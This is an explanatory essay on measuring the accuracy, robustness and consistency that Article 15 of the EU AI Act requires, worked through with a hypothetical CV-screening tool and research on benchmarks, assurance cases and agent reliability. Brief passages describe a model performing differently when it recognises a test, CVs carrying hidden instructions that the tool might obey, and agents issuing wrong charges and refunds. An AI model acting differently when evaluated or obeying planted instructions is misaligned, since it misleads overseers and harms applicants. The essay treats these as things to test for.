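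The appliedAI Institute's guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms. The preamble narrows "appropriate" slightly by tying it to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A vendor whose tool reached 75% would find that figure much harder to defend if rival tools reached 90% on similar CVs than if every tool on the market reached 75%.

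The vendor chooses the metric. It could report that in its September 2027 test the system was 90% accurate, that it found 85% of the suitable applicants, or that 82% of the people it selected were suitable. All three figures are true, and a sales department would probably prefer to report the 90%.

The vendor also chooses whose CVs to test. In its sample, 30% of applicants were suitable. Suppose a real vacancy attracts 1,000 people, of whom only 100 are suitable, and the tool makes each kind of error at the same rate as in the sample. It would send 85 suitable people and 71 unsuitable ones to interview. Its accuracy would rise to 91%, yet nearly half of those interviewed would be unsuitable.

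The article does not set the threshold, the number of runs or the level of confidence. It also does not specify whether the score itself or the bottom of its margin of error has to meet the threshold. The tool's 82% accuracy for people with career breaks passes the vendor's 80% threshold if the score is used, but fails if the bottom of the margin is used. A single run would also satisfy the wording, although it cannot show whether the tool reverses its answers from one run to the next.

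Read literally, the requirement to perform consistently "in those respects" means only that the level of accuracy must stay steady. The tool that scored 90% on both Monday and Thursday met that requirement, even though one applicant in five got opposite answers on the two days. An authority could reply that Article 15 also mentions "inconsistencies" within the system, and that Article 9 requires consistent performance for the intended purpose. For a hiring tool, that should include giving the same CV the same answer. The authority's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but a vendor that had measured only its average accuracy could still argue for the literal one.

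### Should the law set a number?

If lawmakers had required 95% accuracy from every high-risk system, the CV tool would be illegal. Yet software that checks X-rays for collapsed lungs could pass without ever finding one if the condition was rare, and so could a CV tool that rejected everybody. A sensible minimum for both products would have to specify different errors for each, and Annex III alone covers uses as different as hiring and border control.

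A figure that was ambitious when lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024 could also be far too easy to meet by the time the duties apply.

US government scientists favour flexibility too. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes a four-stage method organisations can use to design their own assessments, because requirements and evaluation methods differ so much between uses. The American National Standards Institute, in a notice about the draft (ANSI (2026)), contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests".

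The main objection to open wording is that it lets a company choose its own threshold, and the company gains from a low one. Open wording can also produce unequal treatment. Buscemi and colleagues warn that identical duties may lead to materially different checks across organisations, industries and member states. For example, an applicant in Dublin could have less protection than one in Lisbon under the same law.

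Inspectors may also focus on what is easy to check. The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, divides the evidence into yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and matters of judgement, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use. A poor system could pass every yes-or-no item.

The argument for open wording is convincing for the pass mark but much weaker for other test details. A margin of error, the number of runs and a description of the test population are as useful for systems that read X-rays as for those that screen CVs, and lawmakers could have required all three without setting a pass mark. The European standard on accuracy may still require them, but it is unfinished. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks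 and measurement methods, though whether that would help depends on how good the benchmarks are.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models, and used a language model to reduce those to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the 522 papers, excluded 77, and answered the same 21 questions about each of the remaining 445.

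Almost every paper had a weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which is the most worrying figure for a regulator. In the other 84%, a reader could not tell whether a two-point lead reflected a better model or chance.

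The review points out that some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers. A CV vendor would make the same mistake if it collected its test CVs from a careers course where everyone used the same template.

These percentages are approximate. Two experts reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewed papers date from 2024 or earlier and cover academic benchmarks rather than companies' tests of their own products. The vendor's 2,000 labelled CVs are closer to the real task than most of the benchmarks in the review.

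In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues looked for the same problem in benchmark scores. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that could not rank the models properly, and compared the rankings on the remaining 48.

Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly agreed with one another, so they may not be measuring separate abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, refusing harmful requests or detecting unsafe content, often agreed weakly or not at all.

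A model can score badly on BBQ, a widely used bias test, without being biased. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests.

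BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. A CV vendor that takes a good score as evidence that a model treats men and women equally could be relying on a reasoning test.

The scoring method also mattered. Benchmarks graded by another language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. If the CV vendor replaced its three recruiters with a language model as graders to save €10,000, its accuracy figure could change even if the tool stayed the same.

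Desai and colleagues avoid concluding that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Bias may take several largely unrelated forms, in which case even good tests would agree only weakly. That supports the case for open wording, since no single bias test could then serve every product. It also means that a provider who writes "tested for bias" in a technical file should specify which kind.

### Leaked answers and recognisable tests

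A test loses much of its value if the model was trained on the answers. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that the questions were in the models' training data.

It is less clear how much this inflates scores. The AI company Hugging Face (2025), citing other people's analyses, told NIST that about 3% of benchmark questions can be retrieved directly from public sources, and that performance drops by 15% when this leakage is removed. If only 3% of the questions leaked, removing the leak could not lower the total score by 15%. The drop presumably applies to the leaked questions alone, which would reduce the total by about half a percentage point. That is a small change in an average score, but it could reverse the order of two closely ranked models.

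The obvious remedy is to keep the test secret. In the summer of 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). It starts with image analysis, so for now it will not help anyone choose a hiring tool.

The CV vendor has its own secret test, but it sends the 2,000 CVs to the model company in each weekly rerun. If the contract lets the model company train on customers' data, the CVs could end up in the next version of the model. The recruiters' labels stay with the vendor, which limits the damage, but the vendor should still rule out such training in the contract and replace some of the CVs each year.

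A model might also behave differently when its input is recognisable as a test. The weekly rerun would be easy to recognise because the same CVs arrive together, all for shop and warehouse jobs in 2027. This could happen without any deception, since a model whose developer trained it heavily on test-like material may do better when the input looks like a test.

The vendor could check whether the tool is as accurate in normal use as in the weekly rerun by adding a few labelled CVs to each day's applications and removing their results before a recruiter sees them. If the tool was right about 90% of the CVs in the rerun but only 80% of those added to the daily applications, the declared figure would overstate its accuracy for real applicants. Neither Article 15 nor Annex IV of the EU AI Act expressly requires this check.

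### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

EU lawmakers made accuracy a legal duty a year and a half before NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide on 30 January 2026. The voluntary guide, open for comment until 31 March, covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. NIST accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and its announcement says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

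The agency's next report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), is more useful for reading Article 15. It distinguishes two things that people call accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions that the test questions came from.

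For the CV tool, the first figure is its score on the 2,000 CVs in the test, and the second is an estimate of its score on all similar applications. The second has a wider margin of error because a different 2,000 CVs would have given a somewhat different score. Employers need the second figure, since none of their applicants were in the test. Article 15 does not include this distinction, so a provider could declare the first figure with its narrower margin and make the tool's score seem more certain than it is.

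NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, gives a good example of why an average is not enough. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other with questions about whether arguments were logically valid. On the logic task, the models were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. The models were equally accurate on both tasks but less reliable on one, a difference that average accuracy also failed to show for the two CV tools with ten errors a day.

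The report separates these effects with a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is. This often gives more precise results than a simple average, but it requires more assumptions, which an inspector would have to understand. NIST says no single formula suits every evaluation.

Other government work is closer to real use. NIST's ARIA programme tests language models in varied real-world conditions and combines experts' annotations with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. On 24 November, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on "uplift", roughly the difference AI makes to what people can do. Comparing recruiters' decisions with and without the CV tool would test this, and would show more about human oversight than a benchmark would.

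The EU and the US both belong to NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluation bodies, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network completed its first guidance in July, but the document leaves out the interpretation of results, adversarial testing, and most of the special problems of testing agents (NAAIMES, 2026). Deciding whether a level of accuracy is "appropriate" is a matter of interpretation, so the guidance does not address the difficult part of Article 15.

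### Turning the Act into a list of checks

In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues tried to translate the Act's legal text into specific checks. They divided its duties for high-risk systems into 11 subjects and 48 smaller requirements, then matched these with 66 activities drawn from standards, audit manuals and research. They classified each activity as either a test of how the system behaves or a control, which examines procedures, documents and safeguards.

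Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests.

| Subject | Tests | Controls | What the tests examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0 | 7 | Nothing |
| Robustness and safety, including accuracy | 5 | 2 | Heavy loads, changing data, faults, attacks, confidence scores |
| Privacy and data governance | 1 | 8 | Encryption |
| Transparency | 2 | 6 | Explanations of outputs |
| Fairness | 2 | 3 | Gaps in the data, differences between groups |
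| Society and environment | 1 | 2 | Energy use |
| Accountability | 0 | 5 | Nothing |
| Quality management | 0 | 4 | Nothing |
| Risk management and monitoring | 1 | 8 | Anomalies in use |
| Technical documentation | 1 | 4 | Evidence of performance |
| Record-keeping | 0 | 4 | Nothing |

Some of the imbalance is unavoidable because some requirements can't be tested by experiment. For example, an inspector can only check whether a company has named someone responsible for each task. Human oversight, however, could be tested by planting wrong rejections among the system's decisions and seeing whether reviewers catch them. The mapping lists only controls for it, such as confirming that a person can take over from the system.

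The only activity listed for accuracy under Article 15 is calibration, which checks whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right. A tool that reported 50% confidence in every answer and was right half the time would pass, though it would be no more accurate than a coin toss. The entry on technical documentation calls for evidence of performance but does not specify a measure. None of the five tests for Article 15 consists of giving the system the same input twice.

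The researchers applied the mapping to software that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. The team had tested the software under heavy simulated traffic and with artificial attacks. Several other entries in the mapping describe what the company should do, such as watching for changes in network traffic after an update. The case shows that engineers can fill in the mapping for a real product, but the researchers report no scores, so readers cannot judge whether the software meets Article 15.

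Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a shared vocabulary that others can extend, and it works well as one. Two inspectors who used it would ask for the same kinds of evidence, but they could still disagree about whether the evidence was good enough.

### 488 questions about a hiring tool

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, November 2026) examines almost exactly the CV vendor's situation, a hiring tool built on another company's language model. The academics and their co-authors from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements, then wrote 488 questions to help providers collect evidence for those requirements.

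Some of the questions are excellent. One is what the tool shows recruiters when the difference between two applicants' scores isn't statistically meaningful. Without a warning, a recruiter might interview someone who scored 71 and reject someone who scored 70. Others are how the provider would detect errors caused by another company's system, and whether it has protected the tool against CVs with hidden white text.

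On Article 15, however, Punzi and colleagues suggest no figures and leave the provider to set the thresholds. They ask what threshold represents an appropriate level of accuracy, how the provider identified it and why, and what the numerical threshold for robustness is. If no recognised benchmark exists, the provider has to justify its own. The questions still have some value, because a vendor that had to explain in writing why it may reject 16% of suitable people might choose a lower figure.

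One question is about targets for how long the system runs before it fails and how long a repair takes, which are standard measures of reliability for hardware such as pumps and servers. These measures would count an outage of the CV tool as a failure but not a wrong answer, so the tool could reject 15% of suitable applicants all year without a recorded failure.

The vendor can test anything that shows up in the tool's output, but it can only document the rest. For example, it can remove one item from a CV and see whether the score changes (an ablation test), compare results for different groups, or submit made-up applicants who differ in only one respect.

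A vendor that uses a closed model cannot find out by testing why the model company chose its training data or objectives. To document those reasons, it has to file whatever the model company has supplied, and Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly guarantees that the vendor will receive this information. A vendor that uses an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, can do more, such as analysing which parts of a CV most influenced the score.

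The paper is probably too pessimistic about closed models on one point. It lists tests that detect a drop in quality after a model change as evidence for open models. The CV vendor's weekly rerun also detects such a drop in a closed model, though not its cause.

The researchers have not yet studied how well the questions work in practice. Length could be a problem. At half an hour per question, one employee would need 244 hours, or about six working weeks, to answer them all. A company could also answer every question about a tool that is unfit for use. A small vendor would do better to spend some of that time labelling more CVs.

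### The nearest test for each phrase

The table pairs phrases from the AI Act and Colorado's law with the closest test for the CV tool. All the tests can be run today, and most take little work once recruiters have labelled the CVs.

| Legal phrase | Nearest available test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate level of accuracy" (Article 15) | Score on CVs that recruiters have labelled, with a margin of error | Whether the threshold is acceptable, and whether the recruiters were right |
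| "Perform consistently" (Articles 9 and 15) | Repeated runs on the same CVs, and again after every change | Mistakes that the tool makes every time |
| "As resilient as possible" (Article 15) | Deliberate faults, such as photographed CVs or a training register that does not respond | Faults that nobody thought of, and how much more the vendor could have done |
| Resilient against "unauthorised third parties" (Article 15) | Staged attacks, such as instructions hidden in a CV | Attacks that people invent later |
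| "Feedback loops" (Article 15), if the tool keeps learning | Retraining a copy on the tool's own decisions and comparing errors by group | How well the rejected applicants would have done the job |
| "Sufficiently representative" data (Article 10) | Comparison of the test CVs with real applications by job, country and group | Differences in characteristics that nobody recorded |
| "Effectively overseen" (Article 14) | Planted wrong rejections, with a count of how many recruiters reverse | Whether recruiters are as careful in a busy week |
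| "Known" limitations (Colorado) | Separate results for each group and type of CV | Weaknesses that the vendor chose not to look for |

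## What a checkable reliability record would contain

Even if the CV vendor ran all of those tests, an inspector would have to work out what the results proved together. Engineers address this by writing an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two.

Suppose the vendor rebuilds its tool after the trouble with the language model in February 2028. In September it tests version 4.0 on 1,000 new CVs, and the tool agrees with the panel of recruiters on 940 of them. Before the test, the vendor had written down the claim it hoped to support:

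> From 1 October 2028 to 31 March 2029, version 4.0 will agree with a panel of three experienced recruiters on at least 91% of CVs submitted as text files for shop and warehouse jobs in Ireland and the Netherlands.

The 940 correct answers support this claim only if the test CVs resemble the ones employers receive, the panel's answers are a fair standard, and the vendor tested the version it sells. An assurance case gives separate evidence for each of these conditions, so an inspector can see which one is poorly supported. For example, if all the employers that supplied CVs were volunteers, the test CVs may not be typical, because employers with messy applications may have declined to take part.

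Annex IV of the AI Act requires vendors to document much of the evidence for a system's reliability and to explain their choice of metrics. It does not otherwise require them to explain why their tests justify the accuracy figure that employers read.

### Safety cases for driverless vehicles

Makers of driverless vehicles already write assurance cases, which they call safety cases. UL 4600, a widely used standard for these cases, first appeared in 2020. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), a safety case is an evidence-based argument that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Evidence that a shuttle is safe on a dry campus at 20 km/h would therefore not support a claim that it is safe on icy motorways.

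UL 4600 does not prescribe a technology or a fixed set of tests. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that a company shows it conforms through its own audit and an independent assessment, but that the assessor can be one of its employees. Philip Koopman, the standard's principal author, encourages companies to use an outside firm. A company receives no certificate for conforming and does not have to announce that it conforms, so the public may never learn that the safety case exists.

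The United Nations now uses the same form in its vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, and the final text kept the safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. One binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, which recognise one another's approvals. The other is a template that the United States, China and Canada can each decide whether to adopt.

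The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, does not yet appear to be in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote. But the secretary of the working party that drafted them expected January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The later date fits the six months that countries have to object to a new UN regulation (European Commission, 2025).

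Manufacturers of autonomous vehicles will have to show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also operate an audited safety management system, prove that their simulations are credible, monitor vehicles in use and record safety-relevant data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft template, adds that manufacturers must describe the conditions the system is designed for, including places, road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. A vendor of hiring tools could similarly describe the jobs, countries, languages and file formats its tool is designed for.

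Like Article 15 of the AI Act, the draft template set no numerical performance threshold. Countries' representatives heard in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). Guidance on what evidence to provide was still a draft when the forum voted, and submission of a revised version was planned for September (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).

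In its comments to the US road-safety agency, Consumer Reports (2026) warned that without independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". It also asked the agency to clarify how equivalence with a careful human driver would be measured. Both criticisms would apply to a CV vendor's assurance case, since a company can write pages of confident reasoning around a weak test. But an assurance case still has the advantage of requiring the company to make claims specific enough for an outsider to disprove.

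### The eleven parts

No law requires the entire record below. The middle column contains invented entries for version 4.0, and the last column gives the closest duty in the AI Act.

| Part of the record | Entry for the CV tool | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | At least 91% agreement with the panel, for six months | An accuracy level and its metric, but no period or margin of error |
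| Operating conditions | Text CVs for shop and warehouse jobs in two countries | Intended purpose, input requirements and known circumstances that affect accuracy |
| Frozen versions | Tool 4.0, prompt 22 and a named model release, all kept available | Version details, but no duty to keep old versions available |
| Test sample and its origin | 20 CVs drawn at random from each of 50 employers | Representative data and a description of its main characteristics, but no sampling method |
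| Raw results | Every answer and label, under a code number | Test logs and signed reports |
| Uncertainty | A range of 91.6% to 95.7% | Not specified |
| Repeated runs | Eight runs of every CV | Consistent performance, but no number of runs |
| Stress tests | Reworded CVs, photographs, hidden text and a failed connection | Robustness, but no list of tests |
| Failure analysis | The likely cause of each of the 60 errors | Foreseeable unintended outcomes and risks |
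| Field data | 260 newly labelled applications every three months | A monitoring plan, but no sample size |
| Conditions that withdraw the claim | A new model release, a confirmed fall in accuracy, or 31 March 2029 | Corrective action if the system no longer complies, but no limits on the claim set in advance |

The state laws require much less of this. Colorado's law covers version identifiers and known limitations. California makes employers keep inputs and results for four years. These records would be useful field data if someone analysed them.

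Raw results are useful to keep and take up little storage space. A file with 1,000 rows, one for each CV, could hold the panel's label, the tool's eight answers, the employer's code and the type of job. The vendor could keep that file after deleting the CVs, and an inspector in 2035 could use it to recalculate every figure in the record.

For the failure analysis, a second panel should review the 60 errors together with a random sample of the other 940 CVs, without knowing which are which. Suppose it reviewed only the errors and found that the tool was right in nine cases. Raising the score to 949 would bias it upwards, because the first panel probably also made mistakes among the 940 CVs on which the tool agreed with it, and those mistakes, which helped the score, would go uncorrected.

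### How precise is 94%?

A different 1,000 CVs would have given a slightly different score, so the record needs a 95% confidence interval. The Wilson interval, a good method for percentages, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers (0.94), n is the number of CVs (1,000), and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 92.4% to 95.3%.

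The simpler formula in many textbooks gives almost the same answer here but fails badly with small samples and high scores. If a tool got 20 out of 20 CVs right, the simpler formula would put its accuracy at exactly 100%, with no margin of error. The Wilson interval would run from about 84% to 100%, which is much more sensible for such a small sample.

Both formulas assume that the CVs are independent, but these are not, because 20 come from each of 50 employers. CVs sent to one employer are for similar jobs and may share a template, so if the tool gets one wrong, it is a little more likely to get another from that employer wrong. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when the tool's results on CVs from the same employer are no more alike than its results on any others, and 1 when the tool gets all of each employer's CVs right or all of them wrong.

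Suppose ρ is 0.05. With m CVs from each employer, the sample is worth less by this factor, called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

Dividing 1,000 by 1.95 gives about 513, so the test is only as informative as one with 513 independent CVs. The interval widens to about 91.6–95.7%. It still supports the vendor's claim of at least 91%, but not a claim of at least 92%, which the first interval seemed to support.

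Adding CVs from the same employers would help less than the vendor might expect. If it collected 200 from each of the 50 employers, its 10,000 CVs would be about as informative as 913 independent ones. If it collected five from each of 200 employers, its 1,000 CVs would be about as informative as 833 independent ones. The second test is almost as precise and needs a tenth of the labelling.

Even a small correlation means that the tool works better for some employers than for others. With ρ at 0.05, true accuracy varies between employers with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Some employers would therefore get much less than 94% accuracy, and 20 CVs per employer are far too few to identify them. The record should state that the 94% is an average across employers and that accuracy for a particular employer may be lower.

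None of these calculations accounts for mistakes in the labels or a sample of the wrong kind of CV. A confidence interval measures only chance variation, so a narrow interval around a badly designed test can be more misleading than no interval.

### The same average with different reliability

Two other hypothetical tools are both right 90% of the time. Tool A has a 10% chance of getting any CV wrong on any run. Tool B gets the same 10% of CVs wrong on every run. Each tool's vendor runs every CV through it eight times.

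| Measure | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| CVs right in all eight runs | 43% | 90% |
| CVs right in at least one run | Almost 100% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power, which assumes that each run is independent. Researchers use pass^k for the share of tasks that a system gets right in all k runs, and pass@k for the share it gets right in at least one. A developer that reported only pass@k could make Tool A look nearly perfect.

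Tool B is better for most purposes because its vendor can trace and fix repeated errors. But if Tool B always misjudges an applicant, every employer that uses it will reject that person, whereas Tool A would probably judge them correctly at the next employer. Because consistency doesn't help when the answer is wrong, a record should never report it without accuracy.

Variation like Tool A's is normal for systems built on language models. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) notes that generative AI samples from probabilistic models and by default offers no guarantee of correctness. Developers can usually reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but setting it to zero does not remove all variation. A busy server may process requests in groups of different sizes, which can change the order of its calculations and their rounding errors. These changes may be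 enough to reverse a close decision about a CV, which is a plausible explanation for the differences between Monday and Thursday.

### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Princeton University, contains perhaps the most useful set of measures so far. It defines twelve, in four groups, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety.

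| Group | What it covers | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources | Run each CV eight times |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Reword the prompt without changing its meaning |
| Predictability | Whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy and separates right answers from wrong ones | Compare confidence scores with the panel's labels |
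| Safety | How often the system breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are | Count rejections that rely on a forbidden characteristic |

Their measure of outcome consistency is simple enough to calculate by hand. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Over very many runs, Tool A would score 0.64 and Tool B would score 1.

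With few runs, this measure gives scores that are slightly too high. A task should score 0 if the system's result is effectively a coin toss, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because five tosses often split four to one or even all come out the same. A record that uses the measure should therefore give the number of runs, and an inspector should not compare a score from five runs with one from 50.

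The robustness measures are ratios. If version 3.2 of the CV tool scored 90% on text CVs and 70% on photographs of them, its robustness to photographs would be 70 divided by 90, or 0.78. The measure is capped at 1, so a system that does better under stress still scores 1.

The Princeton researchers tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other simulates airline customer service, where an agent may change bookings or issue refunds. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

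Reliability improved much less than accuracy over those two years. It rose moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on the others. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which would make an audit trail harder to follow. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

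The agents handled broken tools well but reworded instructions less well. Rewording matters for a CV tool because one applicant may write "led a team of five" and another "supervised five people". The vendor can reword 200 of its test CVs and count how many answers change.

Newer models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but on the general tasks it was not clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A vendor that wants to send doubtful cases to a recruiter needs a tool whose confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. If the tool reports 94% confidence for every CV, the recruiter can't use that figure to decide which ones to check.

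These results deserve some caution. The customer service benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26. Each task therefore counts for almost four percentage points, and running it five times does not make the set of tasks more varied. The team also used only one agent design per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety. Still, a finding that held across three companies' models is unlikely to come from one odd task.

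When the team removed the faulty tasks, predictability improved for almost all the agents, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A CV vendor that finds its tool overconfident should check the recruiters' labels before it adjusts the tool. Readers also found a mistake in how an early version of the paper calculated outcome consistency, and the researchers corrected it. Readers could find the mistake because the researchers had published their method, which is a good reason to include formulas and raw results in a reliability record.

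Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement of testing. NIST's draft guide had presented them mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. The comment also asked for transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. In the group's own study, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which the final scores would not have shown.

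*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the wider field, similarly recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task. It adds that systems that act on the outside world need tests of whether they can recover from errors and whether people can control them. For example, if the vendor's certificate-checking agent wrongly rejected an applicant, the record should show whether anyone could reverse the decision before the employer filled the job.

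### Separating hard CVs from an unreliable tool

Averages treat every CV alike, although some are much harder to judge than others. The statistical model that Keller and colleagues used at NIST to estimate the difficulty of each question, a generalised linear mixed model, also estimates the ability of the system. In its simplest form:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. Average difficulty is set to 0, so if the CV tool has a 94% chance of being correct on an average CV, its ability is about 2.75. On a CV with a difficulty of 2, the right-hand side falls to 0.75 and the chance of a correct answer falls to about 68%. The vendor can add a term for each employer to estimate how much accuracy varies between them.

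NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to the NIST summary, some pairs of models clearly differed on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider set of similar questions. Repeating each question narrowed the margin of error for that wider set, so the eight runs in the CV vendor's record would help with precision as well as consistency. The difficulty estimates can also expose faulty questions. For example, if every tool on the market "fails" on a CV that looks easy, the label is probably wrong.

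A more elaborate statistical model does not make up for too little data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026) used four statistical methods to estimate how much of the variation in agents' scores came from the models, the tasks or other causes. For several benchmarks, the results were compatible with no real difference between the models. The study recommends trusting a conclusion about the main source of variation when all four methods agree, and treating disagreement as a sign that the benchmark has too little data to identify that source.

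The sensible choice for a small vendor is to report the Wilson interval with the correction for employers, because an inspector can repeat that calculation in a spreadsheet. A statistician who wants to fit a better model can use the raw results.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some failures are serious enough that even one in 1,000 would be too many. Suppose the vendor wants to show that its tool invents a criminal record for fewer than one applicant in 1,000. It runs a test and finds no such case. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. The vendor needs that chance to be 5% or less:

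0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

It therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A quick approximation, called the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the maximum failure rate being tested. A test on 1,000 CVs with no failures would be much weaker evidence, because a tool that fails on average once in 1,000 cases would pass it 37% of the time.

If the vendor plans a test that allows one failure, it needs about 4,700 trials. If failures cluster by employer as strongly as the ordinary errors do, even the test that allows no failures needs about 5,800 trials. Running the same 300 CVs ten times would not count as 3,000 independent trials, because a CV that produces no failure in one run is likely to produce none in the next.

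Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a failure is very rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation authorities' target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing through tests that this target is met would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on other evidence, such as analysis of the design and of the backup systems that take over when a part fails, which an assurance case can include but a test report cannot.

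A vendor can often test for a rare failure with fewer cases by measuring separately how often the trigger occurs and how often the tool fails when it does. Suppose one applicant in 500 hides an instruction in a CV and the tool obeys 5% of these instructions. The failure then affects one applicant in 10,000, and the vendor would need to test about 30,000 ordinary CVs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. But it can write 59 CVs with hidden instructions, and if the tool ignores them all, the vendor can conclude with 95% confidence that the tool obeys fewer than 5% of instructions of that kind. It can estimate how often applicants hide instructions by searching real applications for hidden text. The conclusion would hold only until applicants started using a different trick.

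A record should list every serious failure separately, because a count of failures does not show when a few cause most of the harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports that this pattern is common for agents. The Princeton safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity, with weights from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent with minor violations in 10% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.975, as an agent with serious violations in 2.5% of tasks. In 1,000 tasks, the second agent might have sent 25 applicants' files to strangers. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide such cases, but a separate list would also show the difference between these two agents.

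### When the claim expires

Evidence from September 2028 gets weaker as jobs, applicants and language models change. In March 2026, NIST reported a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings and described the difficulties of doing so. The CV vendor can check its claim by drawing a random sample of real applications, including rejected ones, and asking recruiters to judge them without seeing the tool's answers.

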